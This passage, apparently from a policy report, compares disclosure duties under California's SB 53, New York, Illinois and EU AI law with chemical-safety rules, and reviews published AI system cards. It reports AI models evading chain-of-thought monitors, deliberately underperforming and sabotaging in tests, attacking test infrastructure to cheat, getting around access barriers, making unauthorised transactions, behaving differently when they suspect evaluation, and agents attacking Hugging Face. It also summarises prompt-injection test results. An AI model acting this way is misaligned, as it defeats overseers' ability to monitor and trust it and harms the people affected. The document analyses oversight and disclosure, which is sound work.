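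The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. The harm must be big enough: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
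- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law leaves out harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

This definition doesn't require the victims to be Californians, so fifty-one deaths in Nairobi count as much as fifty-one in Oakland. A developer that follows the law therefore has to consider people abroad when it assesses its models, but the law doesn't entitle residents of either city to a warning.

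### What everyone can read

| Document | Who receives it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Anyone, on the developer's website | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Changed framework, with reasons for the change | Anyone, on the website | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | Anyone, on the website | Before release or at the same time |
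| Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
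| Yearly summary of incidents, anonymised and aggregated | Legislature and governor, from the Office of Emergency Services | From January 2027 |

Only large developers have to publish a framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

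The duty to explain changes is a good one. A company that weakens a commitment has to publish the new text and a justification, so critics can hold it to its explanation. Seveso operators don't owe their neighbours anything similar when they revise a safety report.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but the basic version contains almost nothing about danger. It gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how much outsiders took part, and other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card.

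Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object that companies don't have to report the specifics of any risk, or update an assessment when they discover a new one. The first objection is slightly too strong, since a summary of results has to include something about what the company found, though the law doesn't set a minimum level of detail. The second is more serious. A Californian developer has to publish a new transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, whereas a Seveso operator has to revise its safety report when new facts justify it.

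Neither document has to tell readers how to protect themselves. A hospital's IT manager, for example, may have to read a system card and work out for herself whether she now needs to patch software faster. A company can also publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so nobody outside the company has a right to comment before it decides on the release.

### What only the state receives

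A developer must publish the transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report on it, even if the model is more capable than any on sale. Letting an outside tester evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment.

An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for these internal models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this and several other duties to meet opponents' objections. The Office of Emergency Services now gets a summary instead, and must restrict access to it to staff with a specific need to know.

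Some secrecy is defensible, because an internal assessment might describe gaps in a company's monitoring that an intruder could exploit, or reveal an unreleased product to competitors. But these risks justify removing passages rather than withholding the whole assessment. California's legislators could have asked for an edited public version, as the Seveso directive does with safety reports.

Incident reports are also confidential. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it doesn't have to include advice on what anyone should do. An American factory's notice of a chlorine leak, by contrast, must include precautions, and the public can read the follow-up.

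The law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request state documents. The legislators explained that releasing this material could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reason is convincing while a flaw remains unpatched, but the exemption has no end date and no public-interest test, so a report stays exempt even years after everyone has patched the flaw it describes.

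The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't mention sharing them with foreign governments, or with a company or hospital harmed in the incident.

The yearly summary is meant to make up for some of this. It will describe, without names, incidents the Office has reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The July 2025 version of the bill would have had the attorney general publish such a summary, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has the Office send it to the legislature and the governor, and doesn't explicitly require anyone to publish it, though a report to a legislature will probably become public anyway. Few companies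 are large enough for the law to cover, so the Office may struggle to disguise them without removing most of the useful detail.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law doesn't restrict this to Californians, so a hospital in Kenya could presumably file a report. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

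### Which incidents count

A critical safety incident, which triggers the duty to report, is any one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

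Three of these require that someone has already been harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights isn't reportable until it leads to an injury, though many people would consider the theft itself a disaster. The matching definition in the law's whistleblower section also covers thefts that result in property damage, so legislators had broader wording available. The Assembly committee lists the narrowing to actual harm among the concessions to opponents.

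CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This description omits the item on deception, which doesn't require any injury. That item could be the most useful of the four because it covers warning signs, but the developer has to notice the deception and then judge whether it shows a materially increased risk of something that could hurt more than 50 people.

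The patient in Kenya whose operation was cancelled after somebody used a model to help break into the hospital's network probably wouldn't appear in any report. The developer could have no duty to report the break-in to California, even if it knew about it. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the developer didn't lose control of the model. A human directed the attack, so it wasn't a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack on one hospital is also unlikely to cause 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

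The threshold has already excluded a much more prominent case, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the attack didn't meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

### Redactions that nobody approves

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

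Chemical law allows secrecy on similar grounds, but a Seveso authority or the EPA can check a company's claim. Under SB 53 the developer alone decides what to redact. It doesn't have to send the state the unredacted version, and readers who suspect that a redaction hides something embarrassing have no procedure for challenging it.

The attorney general could presumably argue in court that an unnecessary redaction makes a document non-compliant, and the original should still exist under the five-year rule. But the attorney general would need a reason to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary. Readers can at least see that something is missing, which is more than the public gets with an incident report.

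### One prosecutor and a million dollars

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

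The Assembly committee records that an earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. Every large developer has revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent

Publicity about a violation might cost the company more. A reader of a safety framework can only complain to the attorney general, whereas a neighbour of an American chemical plant can sue the company over a missing inventory. The law also stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Californians may not have lost much in practice, since many local emergency planning committees lack staff.

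The attorney general also has to learn of a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation, and employees who are punished anyway can go to court. Under the EU's Seveso Directive, by contrast, authorities inspect plants even if no one has complained.

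California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, which closely resembles what SB 53 forbids. SB 53 could still matter in the case because California's unfair-competition law lets him base a claim on a breach of another statute. But SB 53 itself provides only for a fine, and Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct.

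Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab had found. If Bonta is right, a prosecutor with subpoena powers had trouble getting details that the incident-reporting rules never required OpenAI to send.

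### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53, made about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI treated it as capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

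The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level against behavior such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what the model can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, the release would violate SB 53, which makes a company's framework binding.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests and its experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but the company has also said it has no definitive way to measure it and relies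 on proxy tests.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure the new one was below the threshold. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

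The law seems to treat an ambiguous framework differently depending on the accusation. A company accused of making a false statement about its compliance has a defence if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable. It has no such defence if it is accused of failing to comply with the framework itself, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct. If the clarification changed the commitment, the company would also have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

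A spokesperson for the attorney general said the department was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. So the accusers could not learn whether anyone was investigating their complaint.

The episode is still fairly good evidence that publication can work. An outside group compared two public documents, noticed a possible contradiction and got a public answer from the company within days. It needed no special access, so a group in Nairobi could have done the same. But the episode also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, so a lawyer who has watched this dispute might advise a client to promise less.

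### Changes under discussion

After the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend changes to the law. Their report, released on 18 November, proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies instead of leaving this to each company's framework, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under further proposals listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, companies would have to report more kinds of incident, report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom the legislators had cut from SB 53.

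Most of these proposals would help the state more than the public. A report submitted within 48 hours would still be exempt from public-records requests unless legislators changed that too. The proposed state standards and mandatory outside checks could help people abroad even if they never read a report, because a model made safer to meet those requirements would also be safer in other countries.

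None of it seems to be law yet. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that in late November Newsom was still waiting for legislative leaders to agree to a special session, and that legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in early January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

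Federal incident reporting might also affect what California learns. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on advanced AI told developers in October that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it is designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of its own, even if that standard doesn't require companies to report to California. This would spare companies from filing twice, but the state's yearly summary covers only incidents the Office has reviewed, so it could end up with few to include.

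### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and give state officials a fuller copy, and would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced much of this with requirements based on California's, including a published framework and transparency report.

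The law therefore adds little for a reader outside New York. A company can largely satisfy both California and New York with the same documents. The laws differ more in what they give the state. In New York, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, large developers must register, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and issue a yearly report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, incident reports go to officials, and members of the public can't sue under the Act.

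Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent auditor who reviews whether a developer is complying with its own policies, according to Fortune (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030, according to the Assembly committee. An auditor's conclusion could be more useful to outsiders than another framework. The Midas Project had to infer from public documents that OpenAI hadn't applied its safeguards, while an auditor could have checked directly. But an audit that only the company and the state could read wouldn't have publicly settled whether OpenAI had applied them.

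CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This helps explain why the states' publication duties are so similar. Most large developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards voluntarily, so legislators could require publication without adding much to what developers already did.

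### What the European Union sends to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on informing the regulator. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Office can demand documents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

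The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the details. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time it puts a model on the European market, it must normally also submit a Model Report, which explains the risks it assessed, the tests it ran, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Model Report is the closest equivalent in AI law to a Seveso safety report. The Office receives it essentially unredacted, whereas California's officials receive only summaries of the risks from internal use and otherwise have access only to what is public.

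The Code's incident rules also cover more than California's. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. A company may therefore have to report a breach of its network even if nobody is injured. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, though the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

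The public receives much less information. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish this summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

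The EU's condition is odd because it treats publication as a tool for managing risk, which a company can leave unused if it thinks it has better ones. The company makes that judgment first. The AI Office could disagree, but an ordinary European has no obvious way to make it do so. SB 53 is simpler and stronger on this point because a large developer has to publish whether or not it thinks anyone needs to know.

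The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish one document, a summary of the content used to train the model. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which is somewhat like the notice confirming that a factory falls under the Seveso rules.

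### Two kinds of neighbour in the same town

A woman in Antwerp might live near an upper-tier chemical plant and use a hospital that hackers could attack with a frontier model. For the plant, she has the full set of Seveso rights: she gets a leaflet without asking, can find information online and can request a safety report.

She can find out that the model is on the Commission's list, and she can read a summary of its risks if the company decided that the Code required one. Nobody has to tell her about a serious incident or what she might do about it, and the authorities have no duty to ask her opinion before the company releases it.

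Part of the difference is reasonable, since she could do little at home to protect a hospital's network. But the hospital's staff could act on a warning, and the Code doesn't entitle them to one either. The lack of useful instructions to give her also doesn't explain why she has less access to the documents she could use to pressure a company or take part in a decision.

An EU resident can ask the AI Office for a Model Report under the EU's general access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Office would probably refuse on commercial or security grounds, but before withholding commercial secrets it would have to consider whether an overriding public interest justified disclosure. California applies no such test to requests for incident reports, because their exemption is absolute.

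The patient in Kenya doesn't have even this right, because Regulation 1049/2001 gives access to documents only to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the EU, although the institutions may choose to answer others. She could ask the Commission for environmental information on equal terms with EU citizens, because the EU applies the Aarhus rule against discrimination to its own institutions. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, but its scope lists only affected people located in the Union.

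SB 53 does not define "the public". Its findings refer to giving "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, and what developers must publish on their websites happens to be available to everyone. The woman in Antwerp may therefore learn more about a model's dangers under California's law than under a European one. But neither she nor the Kenyan patient has an enforceable right under SB 53, and California could narrow the publication rule without consulting them.

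Other governments are beginning to want their own information from AI companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement laws like SB 53, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) includes mandatory incident reporting in its list of gaps. Australia has agreed to consider a notification duty, according to a Guardian report relayed by UA.News in *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. If these governments adopt such requirements, companies would report directly to officials, but residents would be informed only if the new laws also required officials to tell them.

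## Published safety frameworks and system cards

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but lets them decide most of the content. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anyone could read both companies' accounts of the models' dangers online.

### Two releases, read from outside

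OpenAI's summary, *Safety overview* (2026), makes seven points in under a thousand words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with nearly the same text but runs to roughly 40,000 words (about 248,000 characters), including appendices that OpenAI added later in the month. Reading it would take most of a morning.

The first of the seven points is the most serious. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

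Fifth, OpenAI monitors its models for misbehaviour partly through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

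Astra improves on Sol in most of the other findings. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier option, which was to cheat by attacking the machinery running the test. Sol made a substantial attack on it 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. In another test, where the models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero on the cheating test doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary elsewhere, and the company expanded its caveats six days after the release.

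The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses denser language. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon ("CB-1") but not a new kind ("CB-2"). The model matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1, previously the company's best model at hacking, on every cyber test in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel methods of attack. The company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low".

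When Anthropic tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models in the comparison. For these tests, Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards that customers' requests normally pass through.

System cards vary a good deal in length between companies. In his post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed a 150-page Anthropic card. In a later post, *GPT 5.5*, he called an OpenAI card "stingy" beside Anthropic's "giant doorstops". He reads these documents closely and wants more of them, but even the shorter ones are probably too long for most people.

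### The questions on a chemical-safety sheet

Annex V of the Seveso III Directive lists what people near a chemical plant should be able to find out about it. A person exposed to an AI model could reasonably ask for the same kinds of information about the model.

| Question | Near an upper-tier chemical plant | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the hazard? | Named substances and their main dangers | Help with known chemical and biological weapons; strong hacking skills; misalignment | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws; reasoning that is harder to monitor |
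| What could happen to me? | Main types of accident and possible effects on health | Catastrophic harm from misalignment, at a risk rated "low" | The overview covers abilities and safeguards, not effects on bystanders |
| What should I do? | How the warning will come and how to behave | Customers whom the safeguards block can apply for wider access | No advice to the public in the overview |
| Whom do I ask? | Where to find more information | California requires a way to contact the company | The same |

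Both companies answer the first question quite well. The second is harder, because "low" means little to someone who doesn't know what Anthropic counts as high. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from its most capable general-access model as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the misalignment rating to "low" on 1 September, after the company had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The change was honest, and of the kind a company would least like to publish. But a reader has to compare the two cards to notice it, and even then she can't picture what one step on Anthropic's own scale means.

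People who use the models can work out some precautions. OpenAI tested Astra on deliberately tricky office tasks and told it to get the user's approval before consequential actions. It still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests, compared with 7.4 percent for Sol. A cautious business might therefore decide not to give the model access to its bank account.

The patient in Kenya has no such choice, but her hospital's network manager could use a model to find the network's weak points before an attacker does. Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) that Opus 5.5 will find and fix flaws during ordinary software development, but that Anthropic reroutes many other security tasks to an older model. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus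 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). OpenAI likewise limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first, with a programme for defenders to follow.

These limits are sensible because the same abilities can help attackers. But they restrict the most useful protective action to organisations that know about the programmes, can pay, and pass the checks, whereas a Seveso leaflet is free to the household.

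Anthropic does publish shorter summaries on its Transparency Hub, where it promises to distil its technical assessments into "accessible highlights". The table for Claude Opus 4.7 is more useful to buyers than to people who are exposed to the model but don't buy it. It opens with a product description, gives the release date, lists the cloud services that offer the model, and refers readers to section 8 of the system card for its capabilities.

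### What outsiders had checked

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), the model's launch page, names two outside evaluators. One of them, METR (2026), is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. It had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, without payment, and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

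Anthropic reports in its system card that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. METR describes its work more cautiously, stating that it didn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. Someone who sees METR's name on the launch page could easily assume that METR had confirmed the "low" rating for misalignment.

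The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model. Using 1,810 attacks, it estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for Sol. The news site Forkast reports that the other outside testers included the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

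Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) relays Anthropic's admission that Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The amount of chlorine in a tank does not depend on whether an inspector is looking, but a model may behave better when it suspects a test. If so, any of these test results could be accurate and still reassure the public too much.

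### What the companies leave out

The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted. Some redaction is easy to defend. The report covers how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models, and a full account of the gaps in that monitoring would help an intruder. It also covers unreleased models, and refers to one only as "Model 2". Outsiders can at least tell that the model exists, which they couldn't if Anthropic reported only on products it sells.

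Critics object more to missing results. In his review of the Opus 4.5 card, Mowshowitz complained that Google and Anthropic describe tests without giving the outcomes. There's good reason to hide the questions in a test about growing a pathogen, since they might teach someone how to grow one. The case for hiding the score is weaker, and the score may be the most useful fact in the assessment for an outside critic. It could help an attacker choose a model, much as a national ranking of chemical plants could help him choose a target, but he can also just try several models.

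OpenAI's publication about Astra also weakens the argument that companies must keep their weaknesses secret. OpenAI disclosed that its most capable model could sometimes evade its monitors. If a company can safely publish that, critics can fairly ask why other test results must stay secret. A company may have a good reason in a particular case, but the public can't check it.

Sometimes the gap is in how a company presents a finding. Mowshowitz describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a business's rules against modifying something a customer had bought. The benchmark scored this as a failure, and more explicit wording of the rules stopped it. He notes that Anthropic gave no opinion of the behaviour in the system card but presented it favourably in the launch post, as creative problem solving.

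Publication can also reveal what a company hides from users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's help with building rival frontier models, and that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Users would have had trouble discovering the limits otherwise. A reader quoted the passage in a Hacker News discussion titled *System Card*. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed the safeguard and rewrote its description, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Complaints may have prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

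### Frameworks, and promises that change

A safety framework comes before the system card and states what the developer commits to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. One developer's framework, which METR hosts in a file from November 2025, sorts risks into tiers by what a model can do. It describes the safeguards for each tier, how the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and when the developer might reach the higher tiers. Outsiders can then compare a model's system card with the framework, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

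Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. It puts less weight on binary thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to hugobowne's notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. It also requires regular risk reports, such as Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), alongside the system cards.

A risk report is the closest public equivalent to a Seveso safety report, because the company has to argue that its hazards are under control. In August, Anthropic based its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that existing safeguards would probably limit several kinds of catastrophe. It also listed ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often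 than Anthropic believes. The misalignment section alone is more than 60 pages long.

Version 3.0 also withdrew Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By August, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changed its rules on redaction and review.

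Anthropic can reasonably argue that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and that a threshold written for weaker models may be a poor guide to stronger ones. An updated threshold also isn't necessarily looser. But the pledge was most valuable to outsiders when competition makes pausing difficult, which is the situation the exception covers. People who had been reassured by the pledge had no say in the change. California requires a developer to publish and justify a changed framework, which lets them see what they have lost but gives them no chance to object beforehand.

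Frameworks can also be a poor guide to what a company will do. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release the model to the public. According to Hugobowne's notes, this was because of a separate judgment about the model's hacking abilities, not because the scaling policy required it. The decision may well have made the public safer, but nobody could have used the framework to predict it or to hold Anthropic to it.

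### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure disclosure across companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company satisfies. The indicators cover subjects such as the company's training data, its computing power, the risks of its main model and how people use that model.

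| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

Part of the sharp fall may come from changes in the index, whose 2025 edition had new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The earlier rise also needs careful interpretation, because in 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and some disclosed new information in doing so. Still, most companies were far from open in 2025 by the index's standard. They were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after a model's release.

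IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for the highest.

People exposed to a model may learn little about their own risk even when its developer scores highly. IBM's models are not among the most capable, so its excellent disclosure concerns a smaller hazard. Many indicators also matter more to a copyright holder or a competing researcher than to a hospital. This edition came out before California's law took effect, so it can't show whether legal duties have improved disclosure.

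### Late and missing cards

In 2025, developers released several well-known models before publishing their safety documents. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in late August.

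The delays matter because millions of people can start using a model on the first day. Google and OpenAI both told the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models, so critics could say the companies had broken that promise, or at least stretched it. Critics could do little else because the promise was voluntary.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. When publishing is a voluntary promise, the company that made the promise also decides which models count as "frontier".

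Anthropic also made an error over the word "frontier" in February 2026. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for "all future frontier models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, but its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first misquoted this as "all future models". Anthropic restored the missing word on 10 February, according to the card's change log. Readers of the first version would have expected more reports than Anthropic had promised.

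The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 came out the same day, a few days after the card. In it, Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible". The delay was minor compared with xAI's, but it meant the public got the supporting argument after the model was in use.

A card can also change after people have read it. OpenAI revised Astra's card on 9, 22 and 29 September. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and removed a chart on how often models reason about their graders because it thought the chart was confusing. Recording these changes in a log is good practice, but someone who only read a news story on launch day won't see them.

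### Is a free web page enough?

Free publication online has large advantages over the chemical rules. Anyone can read Astra's card without giving a name, whereas people who want to read the worst-case analysis for an American plant have to find a reading room and show identification. The Brazilian magazine Exame published a Portuguese story about Opus 5.5 online on launch day, and Mynavi News published one in Japanese the next day. People can also ask a chatbot to translate or summarise a card, so English is less of a barrier than it was, at least for people who know the card exists.

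Critics usually object that safety frameworks and system cards are too technical for the public and tell people little about how to protect themselves. Defenders of publication can reply that the public doesn't have to read them, because investors, journalists, customers and researchers anywhere can do so and put pressure on the company. The Toxics Release Inventory seems to have worked roughly this way at its best, so the reply deserves a serious test.

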